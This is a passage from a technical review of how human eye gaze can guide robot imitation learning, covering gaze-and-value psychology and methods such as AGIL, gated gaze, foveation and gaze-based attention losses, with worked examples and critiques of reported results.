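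These results suggest that the operator will look at the cup shortly before the gripper reaches it, then at the tray before the gripper arrives there. A robot can therefore learn from her gaze what the next step involves. Zhang and colleagues report similar behaviour in driving and video games, where people look mainly at areas closely tied to reward, and movement predicts gaze better than ordinary image features do. The results are less informative about the bottle, because someone who carries out a task well may never look at the obstacle she is avoiding.

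### Looking time and choice

If people looked longer at things they liked more, a robot could estimate an operator's preferences by timing their gaze. *Visual fixations and the computation and comparison of value in simple choice* (Krajbich, Armel and Rangel, 2010) reports the best-known test of this idea. Thirty-nine hungry people rated 70 foods from −10 to 10. Each then made 100 choices between pairs of foods that they did not dislike, while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. At the end they ate the food they had chosen in one of the trials, so the choices had consequences.

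Krajbich and colleagues explain the choices with a running score V, which starts at 0 and changes every millisecond. The person takes the left food if V reaches +1 and the right food if it reaches −1. While she looks left,

Vₜ = Vₜ₋₁ + d(r_left − θ·r_right) + εₜ,

and while she looks right,

Vₜ = Vₜ₋₁ − d(r_right − θ·r_left) + εₜ.

Here r_left and r_right are her ratings, d sets the speed, and εₜ is random noise with standard deviation σ. The important number, θ, lies between 0 and 1 and shrinks the value of whatever she is not looking at. Where she looked would make no difference if θ were 1, and the other food would count for nothing until she looked at it if θ were 0.

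The best fit was θ = 0.3, with d = 0.0002 and σ = 0.02. Suppose both foods have a rating of 5. Each millisecond of looking left adds 0.0002 × (5 − 0.3 × 5) = 0.0007 to V on average, so half a second adds 0.35. The noise over the same half second has a standard deviation of about 0.02 × √500 = 0.45, so a single look makes the left food more likely to be chosen but doesn't guarantee it. Even if the food on the right has a rating of 8, looking left moves V toward the left food on average, because 5 − 0.3 × 8 = 2.6, which is positive.

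People chose the higher-rated food only 78% of the time. They tended to choose whatever they had looked at longer, even after accounting for their ratings. They looked left first in 74% of trials, and the people who looked left first most often also chose the left food more often.

Total looking time helped to predict which food a person would take, but the length of an individual look depended very little on how much she liked the food. Looks in the middle of a trial lasted only 6.4 milliseconds longer for each extra point of rating, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. Their length depended more on how hard the choice was, and they were about 34 milliseconds shorter for each point that separated the two ratings. The first look went to the higher-rated food no more often than expected by chance.

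#### Whether looking creates value

The equation implies that looking at something makes a person more likely to choose it. Pleskac (2023) uses the term "attention-induced valuation hypothesis" for the idea that attention increases an option's value. *Overt visual attention modulates decision-related signals in the frontal cortex* found that gaze amplified the brain signals that track accumulated value, which gives the hypothesis some support.

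But looking could also affect a choice by making a person surer of an item's value. *Optimal policy for attention-modulated decisions explains human fixation behavior* assumes that she starts with a guess of zero for every item and moves away from it as evidence arrives. Suppose two foods are both worth 6 to her. If she has looked at the first until the evidence has three times the weight of her initial guess, she estimates its value at ¾ × 6 = 4.5. If the evidence for the second has the same weight as the guess, she estimates its value at ½ × 6 = 3. She prefers the first food only because she has more evidence about it.

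On either account, looking at something unpleasant should not make her want it. With ratings of −5 on both sides, the equation gives −5 + 0.3 × 5 = −3.5 during a look to the left, which pushes V away from the left item. The snack experiment could not test this because it left out the disliked foods. *Urgency Promotes Affective Disengagement* offers some indirect evidence from choices between abstract images. Cues shown beforehand drew people's gaze to one side without making them prefer the image there. When the cue was a disgusted face or unappetising food, people liked that image less.

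The snack data also fail to match two of the equation's predictions. When both foods have the rating r, a look should push V by d(1 − θ)r, so the push doubles when r doubles. The last look should therefore predict the choice better when a person loves both foods than when she hardly cares about either, but it doesn't. The equation also implies that people spend more extra time looking at the food they choose, compared with the other food, when they choose the lower-rated one than when they choose the higher-rated one, but the extra time wasn't noticeably greater.

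People may decide, then look at the option they have chosen before pressing the button. This would explain why they often look last at the option they choose, but not the whole connection between total looking time and choice. Experiments that show people one option for longer also find that they choose it more often. Looking therefore probably influences some choices and reflects others that the person has already made.

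#### Looking at what one rejects

Most snack experiments ask people to pick the food they want, so the food they like is also the one they are trying to choose. *Visual attention modulates the integration of goal-relevant evidence and not value* separated the two by asking people to choose the item they liked in some trials and the one they disliked in others. People's gaze followed the goal, and they looked more at the worse item when asked to pick the one they disliked. If value itself attracted the eyes, they would have looked more at the better item in both kinds of trial. Kovach, Sutterer and colleagues (2014), in *Two systems drive attention to rewards*, had people choose one item to keep or one to discard, and found that gaze moved towards the item they eventually selected.

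A serious difficulty in turning gaze into a reward is that the robot has to know what the operator is deciding before it can infer her preferences from her gaze. If she were choosing a cup to throw away, she would look longest at the one she wanted least.

### Where looking and valuing come apart

Things people fear attract their attention much as things they want do. Carnegie Mellon University's *Look Here!* (2012) describes an experiment by Marvin Leathers and Carl Olson in which monkeys chose between pictures that meant a large or small reward or a large or small penalty. The monkeys chose a small penalty over a large one, but neurons in LIP fired most for the large reward and the large penalty. The university compares this to noticing both a $20 bill and a snake on the pavement.

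The finding rests on a brief period at the start of each trial, and *Amygdala neural activity reflects spatial attention towards stimuli promising reward* cautions that the neurons involved may not be the ones researchers usually record in LIP. Leathers and Olson (2017), in *In monkeys making value-based decisions, amygdala neurons are sensitive to cue value*, did find neurons in the amygdala that distinguish good from bad. An eye tracker cannot pick up that distinction, but the operator's steering often reveals it, because she moves the gripper towards the cup and keeps it away from the bottle. If the gripper has not yet gone near either, the robot would do better to ask her.

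People looked at the obstacle only sometimes in Johansson's experiment, but a good deal in Voudouris and Brenner's study, where they were walking towards a table. So a robot cannot assume the path is clear because the operator hasn't looked at an obstacle. When she does look, her gaze doesn't distinguish a heavy box that is in the way from a bottle that would break. She would steer the gripper around both, so its path doesn't distinguish them either. Where she looks after the arm has passed could help tell them apart. She should lose interest in the box, but she may well check the bottle again if someone bumps the table. She could also mark the objects the robot must never touch.

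**Uncertainty.** People also look at things to find out about them. *Fixation patterns in simple choice reflect optimal information sampling* calculates that a person choosing between items should look at those whose estimated value is both high and uncertain. The brain also seems to respond to both value and uncertainty. *Uncertainty modulates visual maps during noninstrumental information demand* reports recordings from 68 LIP neurons in monkeys that saw cues for a 0%, 50% or 100% chance of reward. The neurons fired more for 100% than for 0%, and their response to 50% was above the midpoint. A long look at the left cup could therefore mean that the operator wants it or that she can't tell whether it is full. The robot could display the missing information, such as the cup's weight, and see whether she stops looking.

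**Novelty.** A sudden flash or movement raises activity in LIP even when it is irrelevant to the task. If a lamp flickers behind the table, the operator may look at it before she can decide not to. Software can detect many such looks because they follow a change in the image within a fraction of a second and land where a saliency map would predict. It should keep them as weak evidence, since a bottle starting to tip is also a sudden movement. Whether she looks again is more informative. She will probably ignore the lamp after a few flickers, but she would keep watching a bottle that wobbled.

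Knights (2026), in *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost*, found that people look more at living things than at non-living ones. In 2,619 photographs containing both, the density of human attention was 0.45 on living things and 0.37 on non-living ones. People also looked slightly more at small objects than at large ones (0.37 against 0.34). Knights then trained an image-recognition network to attend where people had looked. Its preference for living things grew from 0.021 to 0.029, still well below the human difference of 0.077, and it switched from favoring large objects to favoring small ones. The changes were slight and did not reduce the network's accuracy, but they show that a model can pick up human habits of looking along with the useful information.

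When a colleague is standing behind the table, the robot's designers could compare how often the operator looks at him with how often people do when they view the same scene without a task. If she looks at him no more than they do, her looks probably have nothing to do with the robot. If she looks more often as the arm swings towards him, she is probably worried about him.

People tend to look near the middle of a picture whatever it shows. Zhang and colleagues note that this effect is especially strong in recordings from a person's own viewpoint, since people turn their heads towards what interests them. If a cup is in the middle of the monitor, the operator will sometimes look at it only because of its position. A designer can subtract the operator's average gaze map over many different scenes, but this would also remove some deliberate looks if she habitually centres the camera on her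 target. A better test is to move the camera and see whether her gaze stays on the cup or returns to the middle.

An operator can ignore something important because they already know where it is. Bisley and Goldberg describe recordings in which neurons in the lateral intraparietal area responded less to a possible target after the monkey had looked at it and found no reward there. This weaker response saves the monkey from checking the same place twice. Ballard, Hayhoe and Pelz found that people copying a pattern of blocks often looked back at the pattern twice for each block, apparently because they preferred looking again to remembering. How long people can rely on one look seems to depend on how easy it is to look again, so a robot can't assume a fixed period.

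A record of earlier looks could show whether the operator checked the bottle carefully at the start of the session. The designers could also move the bottle in a simulation, without warning, to see whether she changes her path. If she does, the bottle matters to her even if she rarely looks at it.

**Covert attention.** The operator can watch the bottle from the corner of her eye while looking at the cup. Itti and Koch estimate that deliberately shifting attention takes 200 milliseconds or more, about as long as moving the eyes, so she gains little time by keeping her eyes still. But she may need them on the cup to guide the gripper. Psychologists detect covert attention by flashing a small dot at different places and measuring where people respond fastest, but the flashes would distract her during real work. A more practical sign is that she corrects her steering when the bottle moves, while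 the tracker shows her looking elsewhere.

Saran and Short (2020), in *Efficiently Guiding Imitation Learning Agents with Human Gaze*, conclude that a feature that attracts gaze must be important but that an important feature need not attract gaze. The first claim is too strong, because a flickering lamp, the middle of the screen and a colleague's face all attract looks without being important to the task. To compare human and agent attention, they measured how well the attention of trained agents in six Atari games matched human gaze as predicted by a network. Their measure penalises an agent for ignoring places where people are predicted to look but not for attending to others, and a lower score means a better match. Agents scored between 1.72 and 3.55 against predicted gaze for the game they had learned, which was always better than the score of an agent trained on another game, though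 sometimes only slightly. For Phoenix, the Phoenix agent scored 3.55 and the Ms. Pac-Man agent 3.59. In Breakout, the successful agent attended to more of the screen than the predicted gaze covered, which fits the view that gaze leaves out useful features.

### Whether experts ignore misleading cues

Methods that train a policy on gaze usually rely on an expert who looks at what matters and not at misleading cues such as the brake light on the dashboard. Practice helps with this, but even heavily trained animals can be better at it on some days than on others. Bisley and Goldberg describe monkeys that searched for a target while one object, green and brighter than the rest, stood out but was never the target. Over tens of thousands of trials, the monkeys learned to ignore it, and LIP neurons came to respond less to it than to ordinary objects. On the monkeys' best days, fewer than 2% of first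 eye movements went to the bright object. On other days, more than 5% did, and the neurons responded to it at least as strongly as to its neighbours.

Experienced drivers also seem to know where to look. Saran and Short cite a study by Yamani and colleagues in which novice drivers became better at anticipating hazards after watching videos of experts' gaze, so the gaze must have contained information the novices lacked. This is evidence that experts look at hazards, but training a policy on their gaze also requires that they not look at anything misleading.

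*Mind the Gap* (Ryu and Wallraven, 2026) shows how much the usefulness of human attention can vary within a single event. Thirty licensed drivers watched two-second clips from 100 traffic videos, half of which led to an accident, and predicted whether one would happen. Their score, which balances missed accidents against false alarms on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.46 for clips ending 4.5 seconds before the event to 0.88 for clips ending half a second before it. Agreement between drivers rose from 0.13 to 0.77, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Two commercial vision-language models from 2025 did slightly better than the drivers on the earliest clips, scoring 0.54 and 0.55, but both reached only 0.62 on the last clips.

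Ryu and Wallraven also emphasized the parts of the video where the drivers had looked, then showed the edited video to the models. This helped, but written advice to watch the vehicles helped more. Several seconds before an accident, people may not yet know what to look at, so a gaze map from those seconds is weak evidence about the cause. The study did not compare drivers by experience, so it can't show whether experts would have found the danger earlier.

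Even an expert's gaze can misrepresent what matters to a task. A good driver looks at the dashboard to check her speed, so her gaze map also marks the area around the misleading light as relevant. An experienced operator may need fewer looks at a bottle whose position she knows, so her gaze map could omit something important that a nervous beginner would check constantly. Designers could measure both errors before collecting a large dataset by placing a harmless but misleading marker beside the correct cup, recording experts and novices doing the same task, and counting how often each group looks at the marker and at the bottle.

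## Gaze as an input to the policy

The most direct way to use a gaze map is to change the image the policy receives. Software can dim parts of the image or add the map as an extra layer, as described earlier, or it can keep the image sharp only around the operator's gaze point. When the operator is absent, most of these methods rely on a network that predicts where she would have looked.

### AGIL

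*AGIL* (attention guided imitation learning; Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2018) set the pattern for this work. Three amateurs played eight Atari games for a total of 1,335 minutes while an eye tracker recorded their gaze. As in the *Atari-HEAD* recordings described earlier, the game advanced only when the player pressed a key.

The first part of AGIL is a gaze network. It receives the last four frames of the game, because a single frame does not show which way a bullet is flying, and a map of how each part of the picture has just moved. Separate branches process the frames and the motion, and the network averages their results into a predicted gaze map P. Training compares P with the recorded map Q and minimises

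KL = Σ Qᵢ log(Qᵢ / Pᵢ), summed over all places i in the image.

The loss is zero when the maps agree and grows when P is low at a place where the player looked. If the player looked at only one place, the loss is log 2, or 0.69, when P is 0.5 there and 4.6 when P is 0.01.

The network predicted gaze well, scoring above 0.93 in every game on a standard measure where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect map scores 1. A saliency program that uses only the image scored between 0.35 and 0.69. Fifteen minutes of recorded gaze were enough for the network to score above 0.94 in seven of the eight games. But people look at the same game differently. The correlation between predicted and recorded maps was 0.478 when the network was trained and tested on the same player, and 0.387 when it was tested on another. A robot trained on one operator's gaze would therefore predict a colleague's less accurately.

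The second part is a policy network with two paths. One processes the raw image I. The other processes the image multiplied, pixel by pixel, by the predicted gaze map M. AGIL then averages the two results:

output = ½ [f(I) + g(M ⊙ I)],

where ⊙ stands for the pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The raw image is there because players remember things that they are not looking at. At the table, the bottle that the operator checked a moment ago would be almost black in the masked image but still visible in the raw one. When AGIL plays, it needs no eye tracker and no person, but the gaze network has to run at every step.

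The two-path policy predicted the players' actions more accurately than plain behavioural cloning in games with several things to watch. Accuracy rose from 46.0% to 61.6% in Seaquest and from 54.6% to 70.6% in Ms. Pac-Man, but hardly changed in Freeway, Enduro and Riverraid. The average score over 100 plays rose in all eight games. The gain was smallest in Freeway (3.4%), where cloning already came close to the maximum score, and largest in Breakout, where the score rose twelvefold, from 1.6 to 19.9. That was still far below the 401 scored by a reinforcement learning agent with 200 million training samples.

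### What produced the gains

The comparison with behavioural cloning is not quite fair, because some of AGIL's improvement may come from its larger network. AGIL has two paths and a gaze network, while the cloned policy has only one path. Saran and Short's later method avoids this problem because it uses gaze without adding any learnable parameters, according to *Selective Eye-gaze Augmentation To Enhance Imitation Learning In Atari Games* (Thammineni, Manjunatha and Esfahani, 2020).

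Network size is probably not the whole explanation. Zhang, Liu and colleagues also tried a two-path policy whose second path received an image blurred away from the player's gaze point. Its accuracy in Seaquest was 51.4%, compared with 46.0% for cloning and 61.6% for the masked version. In that game, then, adding a second path accounted for at most about 5 percentage points, and the mask added another 10. A cleaner test would give the second path an unmasked copy of the image.

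The mask may also contain information about motion. The paper describes the policy's input as the current frame, but the gaze network receives four frames and a motion map. If the policy sees only that frame, a predicted gaze point ahead of the ball in Breakout would indicate where the ball was going. That would help, but a policy could get the same information from the earlier frames without anyone recording gaze.

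During play, AGIL uses gaze that a network predicts from the screen, while the cloned policy uses none. In principle, a policy could learn everything in that prediction from the screen alone. Predicted gaze can still make learning easier when demonstrations are scarce, because it points to the few pixels that matter, but it can't reveal what a particular person wants at a particular moment. Zhang, Liu and colleagues give the example of two identical enemies, one to the left of the player's submarine and one above it, where only the player's gaze shows which one she is after. Recorded gaze provides this information, but during play the gaze network has to infer the target from the screen.

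Likewise, when the operator is present, her gaze shows which of the two cups she wants. Once she has gone, a gaze network will either favour whichever cup operators usually chose in that position or spread its predicted gaze map over both.

### A gate that switches gaze off

AGIL applies its mask to every frame, although people often look at things that have nothing to do with their next action. Thammineni and colleagues added a gate, a small network that computes a number h from the image and sets

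c = 1 if h is positive, and c = 0 otherwise.

A gate multiplies the predicted gaze map by c, which is either 1 or 0, and so either keeps the map unchanged or blanks it out. The policy then combines features of the image with features of the resulting map. The gate learns when gaze is useful from errors in the predicted actions, without any labels marking those frames. In one stretch of Breakout, the gate was closed while the ball moved away from the paddle and open while it came back. Across six games, the share of frames in which the policy used gaze ranged from 7% (Seaquest) to 37% (Asterix).

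The table compares average scores from the original AGIL experiment with those from the 2020 study for the four games they share. The 2020 study re-ran both cloning and AGIL using *Atari-HEAD*.

| Game | Cloning, 2018 | AGIL, 2018 | Cloning, 2020 | AGIL, 2020 | Learned gate, 2020 | Random gate, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1.6 | 19.9 | 1.8 | 7.3 | 7.1 | 3.4 |
| Centipede | 5,543 | 9,515 | 528 | 12,099 | 13,023 | 7,086 |
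| Ms. Pac-Man | 1,070 | 1,755 | 265 | 1,008 | 1,258 | 542 |
| Seaquest | 252 | 789 | 104 | 233 | 305 | 231 |

AGIL beat cloning in these games both times, but by very different margins. In Phoenix, one of the other two games, AGIL did worse than cloning (3,503 against 4,461), so applying a mask to every frame can hurt performance.

The learned gate clearly beat AGIL in four of the six games and tied with it in Breakout. Thammineni and colleagues also claim a significant advantage in Centipede (p < 0.01), but this doesn't fit their figures. The difference of 924 points is only about 0.8 standard errors, given standard deviations of more than 4,300 over 30 games, so it could easily be chance.

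The random gate, which belongs to the same network but opens and closes by chance, scored lower than the learned gate in every game. So the timing matters, and the learned gate's advantage can't come only from a larger network. Oddly, AGIL predicted the players' actions better than the gated policy in four of the six games. The researchers point out that the player's actions while the ball in Breakout is flying away affect accuracy but not the score.

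If the bottle never fell in the demonstrations, the operator's glances at it would seldom have changed her next movement. The risk is that a gate trained this way would learn to switch off the gaze input whenever she glances at the bottle.

### Another layer instead of a mask

*ViSaRL* (Liang, Thomason and Bıyık, 2024) replaced the eye tracker with a mouse. A person clicks on the parts of an image that she considers relevant to the task, and the software puts a Gaussian around each click to make a saliency map. An earlier version of the paper reports 30 images per task, with about 25 clicks and 30 to 60 seconds per image, or at most half an hour of work. A network then learns to predict the maps for all other images. A ready-made saliency network could not replace the person, because it consistently picked out the robot arm but missed the drawer handle.

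Clicks have an advantage over gaze because they record what the operator judges to be important. She can click on a bottle she rarely looks at, and she won't click on a flickering lamp just because it catches her eye.

Liang and colleagues tried several ways of giving the map to a policy that learned four simulated tasks by reinforcement learning: reaching for a target and opening a drawer, a faucet and a door. On average, the policy succeeded in 46% of attempts with the plain image, 5% with the map alone, 36% with the image multiplied by the map, and 58% with the map added as a fourth layer beside red, green and blue. These averages come from three training runs, and the results for the drawer varied a lot between runs.

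The difference between the mask and the extra layer is easy to see in the network's first step, where each filter adds up weighted values from the layers of the image:

response = w₁·red + w₂·green + w₃·blue + w₄·map.

If the gaze map doesn't help, training can bring its weight, w₄, close to zero, leaving the policy with the ordinary image. A mask, however, removes pixels that no later weight can recover. AGIL masks the image in one path but avoids this loss because its other path receives the raw image.

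The same paper also describes a way to use the maps only in pretraining. The researchers hid random patches of both images and maps, trained a network to fill them in, then froze the network and used it to process images for the policy. This policy succeeded 57% of the time, against 48% when the network was pretrained on images alone. Also giving the policy predicted maps during the task raised success to 65%. On a real arm that learned from ten demonstrations per task, the version with maps in both stages succeeded in 27 of 40 attempts, and the version without maps succeeded in 14. Ten annotated images per task were enough for this. The gain is large, but the tasks were simple, such as picking up an apple.

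**Gaze-modulated dropout** is gentler than a mask. Ordinary dropout switches off random units of a network during training so that the network does not depend too heavily on any of them. Yuying Chen and colleagues made units for places the driver looked at less likely to be switched off. Thammineni and colleagues report that this reduced the error in predicted steering by 23.5%, though the brake-light example showed that a lower prediction error does not guarantee better driving. The policy needs a predicted gaze map after training only if engineers leave dropout on, and they usually turn it off. Banayeeanzade and colleagues later compared several of these methods, and the training loss described in the next section, on the same recordings.

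### Foveation

Foveation imitates the human eye by giving the policy high resolution at the gaze point and low resolution elsewhere. *Look, Focus, Act* (Chuang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) describes how Kim, Ohmura and Kuniyoshi used gaze to switch a robot from a coarse picture of the whole scene to a sharp crop when an action needed precision.

In one experiment, a robot threaded needles using two smaller images made from each 1,280 by 720 pixel camera image. One was a 128 by 72 copy of the whole scene, and the other was a sharp 142 by 120 crop around the gaze point, which a network predicted from the small copy. The robot used only the small copy for fast reaching movements and only the crop for slow, careful ones, and it succeeded in 13 of 16 attempts. It succeeded twice with only the small copy and never with the entire sharp image, although training on the entire image took 220 hours instead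 of 8. When the fast movements relied on the crop, the robot could not even pick up the thread.

Chuang and colleagues built foveation into a vision transformer, a network that compares every patch of an image with every other. The operator wears an eye-tracking headset, steers two robot arms with her hands, and uses her head to move a third arm that carries the camera. The software centres each image on her gaze point, then covers it with small patches in the middle and larger ones further out. It shrinks the patches to the same size and passes them to the transformer as tokens. This takes 20 tokens, compared with 324 if small patches covered the whole image.

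After training, either a separate network predicts the gaze point from a reduced copy of the current image, or the policy itself predicts the next gaze point along with the next movements. The table shows the results for six simulated tasks with pretrained image networks. The success rates are simple averages over the tasks, and the computation is for the transformer alone, on a batch of 64 images.

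| Policy | Tokens | Computation (billion operations) | Time per training step | Success | Success with distracting objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small patches everywhere | 324 | 1,905 | 833 ms | 70% | 45% |
| Large patches everywhere | 20 | 127 | 110 ms | 66% | 36% |
| Foveated, separate gaze network | 20 | 116 | 124 ms | 74% | 51% |
| Foveated, policy predicts gaze | 20 | 116 | 108 ms | 63% | 50% |

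Foveation reduced the transformer's computation by 94% and the memory needed for training by about 80%. Using large patches everywhere saved nearly as much, because the savings come from having few tokens. Gaze determines how much useful detail those tokens contain, so the fairest test of gaze compares the foveated policies with the large-patch policy. In that comparison, the policy with a separate gaze network scored 8 points higher when there were no distracting objects and 15 points higher when there were.

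Foveation showed no such advantage on the real robot. The foveated policy with a separate gaze network dropped a ball into a hoop in 62% of attempts, against 64% for the policy that used small patches everywhere, and inserted a toothbrush into a hole in 18%, against 24%. With distracting objects, the figures were 56% against 48% for the ball and 14% against 18% for the toothbrush. With 50 attempts each, none of these differences is strong evidence for either policy. The simulated results also somewhat overstate every method's performance, because they use the best of ten checkpoints from each training run. The evidence that foveation saves computation is much stronger than the evidence that it improves a robot's success rate.

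### When the crop misses the cup

Suppose the camera image is 1,280 pixels wide and shows 80 cm of table, or 16 pixels per centimetre. The two cups are 8 cm wide and their centres are 10 cm apart. A crop of 142 pixels covers 8.9 cm, or about 4.4 cm on either side of the predicted gaze point. The crop includes the full width of the left cup if the prediction is less than 0.4 cm from the cup's centre, and misses the cup entirely if the error exceeds 8.4 cm.

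Small errors are not the main worry. The gaze network of the needle-threading robot typically missed by less than 0.7% of the image's width, which is about half a centimetre here. The costly mistake is to predict the wrong object. If the gaze network picks the right-hand cup, the left one disappears from the crop C. Any two scenes I and I′ that differ only outside the crop then look the same to the policy:

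C(I) = C(I′), and therefore π(a | C(I)) = π(a | C(I′)).

A policy that receives only the crop will take the same actions whether or not the left cup is there, however it is trained. The error can also persist, because as the gripper moves toward the right-hand cup, the scene comes to resemble demonstrations in which operators looked at that cup, so the next gaze prediction will probably land there too.

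Something similar seems to have happened in one of Chuang and colleagues' tasks, where the robot has to put a package on a small hook. The robot must shift its gaze from the package to the hook, but large outer patches blur the hook. The policy that predicts its own gaze from this blurred image succeeded in 30% of attempts, compared with 57% for the policy whose gaze network processes an evenly reduced copy of the whole image and 68% for the one that uses small patches everywhere. It therefore seems sensible to predict gaze from the image before foveating it.

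Even a correct crop can be dangerous, because the policy can't steer around an object missing from its input. A crop centred on the left cup, for example, leaves out a bottle 15 cm away. *Gaze-Regularized Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) describes a milder case, in which the researchers gave a pretrained policy images with less detail away from the gaze point. Success on a set of simulated tasks fell from 85.9% to 78.5%. They suspect the policy had lost useful context such as the shape of the table.

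A method that keeps the whole image does better with the bottle, but may not with the cup. In AGIL, the bottle is visible to the raw path throughout, so the policy can still avoid it. But suppose the masked path favours the right-hand cup, which is the wrong one, by 0.9 to 0.1. Because the cups are identical, the raw path gives each 0.5, and the average favours the wrong cup by 0.7 to 0.3. If the image contained good evidence for the left cup and the raw path favoured it by 0.9 to 0.1, the average would be a tie.

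*FoveaVLA* (Chen, Zha and colleagues, 2026) combines the whole view with a sharp crop. The crops come from annotations of existing robot demonstrations instead of human gaze. Each annotation is a box around the gripper, the object and any target area. While the robot carries out eight control steps, the policy predicts the box for the next image. The software cuts out a square around that box and passes the crop to the policy along with the full view.

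In their experiments, a policy with two ordinary colour cameras and no crops succeeded in 25.0% of 48 real trials. Training it to predict the boxes, still without crops, raised this to 31.3%, and giving it the crops as well raised it to 66.7%. So most of the benefit came from the extra detail, and little from learning which region mattered. Adding depth information raised success to 77.1%, against 52.1% for a policy with a camera on the robot's wrist. Crops were not enough on their own, since a policy with crops but only a single camera and no depth succeeded in only 20.8% of trials.

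The predicted boxes were imprecise. On average, their overlap with the annotated box was 46.5% of the total area the two covered. To prepare the policy for such errors, Chen and colleagues made the crops larger than the boxes, shifted or enlarged 45% of the crops in training, and used the full view for one training crop in ten. But every shifted crop still contained the annotated region, so the policy never trained on a sharp crop of the wrong cup. A designer could add such examples, paired with the correct movement, so that the policy learns to rely on the full view when the two conflict. That would work for a red cup and a blue one if the instruction named the colour. For two identical cups, the robot could check whether the predicted gaze map has two peaks of similar height and, if so, ask which cup is meant before reaching.

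## Training a policy to attend where the operator looked

Instead of giving the policy gaze as an input, engineers can use it only in training, to correct the policy's own attention. The combined loss is

L = L_action + λ · L_attention.

L_action is the error in the predicted action, and L_attention is the mismatch between the policy's attention and the operator's gaze map. The weight λ (lambda) sets how much the mismatch counts, and if it is 0, the method is ordinary behavioural cloning.

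Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce both errors. The trained policy computes its actions from its ordinary inputs alone, so the robot needs neither an eye tracker nor a network that predicts gaze. Some demonstrations can lack gaze data, because the software can leave L_attention out for them. Banayeeanzade and colleagues tested this in two Atari games, and GABRIL still worked reasonably well when only 20% of the recordings included gaze data.

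The loss needs a measure of attention from inside the network. A convolutional network turns an image into a coarse grid of numbers called activations, and researchers treat large activations as a sign of attention to the corresponding parts of the image. A transformer calculates attention weights, which set how much each image patch contributes to the next step. Both measures are imperfect because later layers can discard information from high-scoring parts of the image.

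### Predicting gaze as a second task

One method does without an attention map. Bera, Goecks and colleagues (2021), in *Gaze-Informed Multi-Objective Imitation Learning from Human Demonstrations*, gave a drone's policy two outputs: the joystick command and the point on the screen where the pilot was looking. Both outputs draw on the same internal features, so whatever the network learns in order to predict gaze is also available for choosing the action. Later papers call the method GRIL. With a for the recorded action, g for the recorded gaze point, and hats for the predictions, its loss is

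L = λ₁ ‖ĝ − g‖² + λ₂ ‖â − a‖².

Both weights were 1, and a comparison policy without gaze had λ₁ = 0.

The pilot flew 200 searches for a yellow truck in a photorealistic simulated forest. Unlike the Atari games, the simulation did not pause for the pilot. Bera and colleagues trained six policies with gaze and six without on 180 of the flights, then flew each policy 100 times from the starting positions of the other 20. The policies trained with gaze reached the truck in 30.5% of flights, compared with 16.8% for the others. A statistical test gave p = 0.031, the lowest two-sided value possible with six pairs, so gaze presumably helped in every pair.

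The other results are less encouraging. The gaze policies probably didn't take shorter paths when they succeeded. Bera and colleagues conclude that they did, because the gaze policies scored 0.14 for path efficiency against 0.08, but this score normally counts a failed flight as zero. Dividing each score by the corresponding success rate gives about 0.46 and 0.48. The collision rate hardly changed either (50.8% against 52.5%), although the pilot often looked at nearby obstacles and the network learned to predict those looks. A robot could likewise learn to predict the operator's glances at the bottle without getting better at avoiding it.

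Predicting a single point can also give a spot where the operator never looked. If the operator looks at the cup half the time and at the bottle half the time in similar scenes, the guess with the lowest squared error is the bare table between them, whereas a gaze map can mark both objects.

### Measuring the mismatch

Saran and Short compare whole maps in their coverage-based gaze loss (CGL). Their software combines the activations of the last convolutional layer into one grid and applies a softmax, which makes every value positive and the total equal to 1. If f is this attention map and g is a gaze map that also sums to 1, the loss is

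KL(g‖f) = Σ gᵢ log(gᵢ / fᵢ), summed over all cells i.

AGIL's gaze network uses the same formula to learn where people look. Here it corrects the policy itself.

Suppose the image has only four cells and the operator divides her gaze equally between the first two, which hold the cup and the bottle. Then g = (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0). Uniform attention costs

0.5 log(0.5/0.25) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.25) = 0.69,

and attention of (0.05, 0.45, 0.25, 0.25) costs

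0.5 log(0.5/0.05) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.45) = 1.20.

Both policies give half their attention to cells the operator never looked at, but the second also gives almost none to the cup. Missing a place she looked at therefore adds more to the loss than spreading attention too widely.

Saran and Short write that CGL has no penalty for attention to places where the demonstrator did not look. The terms for those cells are indeed zero, because g is zero there. But attention sums to 1, so whatever goes to those cells is missing from the others. If a share m of the attention falls on the cells she looked at, then

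KL(g‖f) = −log m + KL(g‖f/m).

The first part is the penalty for stray attention, which is 0.69 when m is one half. The second part is the penalty for dividing the remaining attention badly, which is 0 for uniform attention and 0.51 in the second example. Saran and Short also argue that making a network attend in proportion to how often people look at each place would be too restrictive, but their loss reaches zero only when the proportions match exactly.

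GABRIL uses a squared error instead. Its software takes the absolute value of each activation, averages over the layer's channels (the separate grids of activations that the layer produces), applies a softmax, and enlarges the result to the size of the image. With M pixels and N images, the loss is

L_attention = (1/NM) Σ ‖attention map − gaze map‖².

The highest value in GABRIL's gaze map is 1, so the map for the example is (1, 1, 0, 0). The table compares the two losses.

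| Policy's attention | KL loss | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0) | 0 | 0.13 |
| (0.4, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1) | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| (0.25, 0.25, 0.5, 0) | 0.69 | 0.34 |
| (0.05, 0.45, 0.25, 0.25) | 1.20 | 0.33 |

The KL loss rises steeply when the policy puts almost no attention on the cup, while the squared error hardly changes. But the KL loss is the same whether stray attention is spread thinly or concentrated on one cell. The squared error is slightly higher when that attention is concentrated, which could matter if the cell contains a misleading brake light.

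Neither loss measures how much the operator cares about what she sees. If the cup gets 95% of her gaze and the bottle 5%, a policy that gives the bottle 0.5% of its attention has a KL loss of just 0.07.

#### Blurring parts of the image

The contrastive method of Biswas, Pardhi and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Causal Confusion in Driving Agents via Gaze Supervision*, changes the images. The researchers recorded drivers' gaze in a virtual reality simulator, then made two copies of each image o. In the positive copy o⁺ they blurred everything the driver had not looked at, and in the negative copy o⁻ they blurred what the driver had looked at. If ψ(o) stands for the features that the network extracts, the usual form of such a loss is

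max(0, ‖ψ(o) − ψ(o⁺)‖² − ‖ψ(o) − ψ(o⁻)‖² + c),

where c is a chosen margin. Training therefore keeps the features nearly the same when the dashboard is blurred and makes them change when the pedestrian is.

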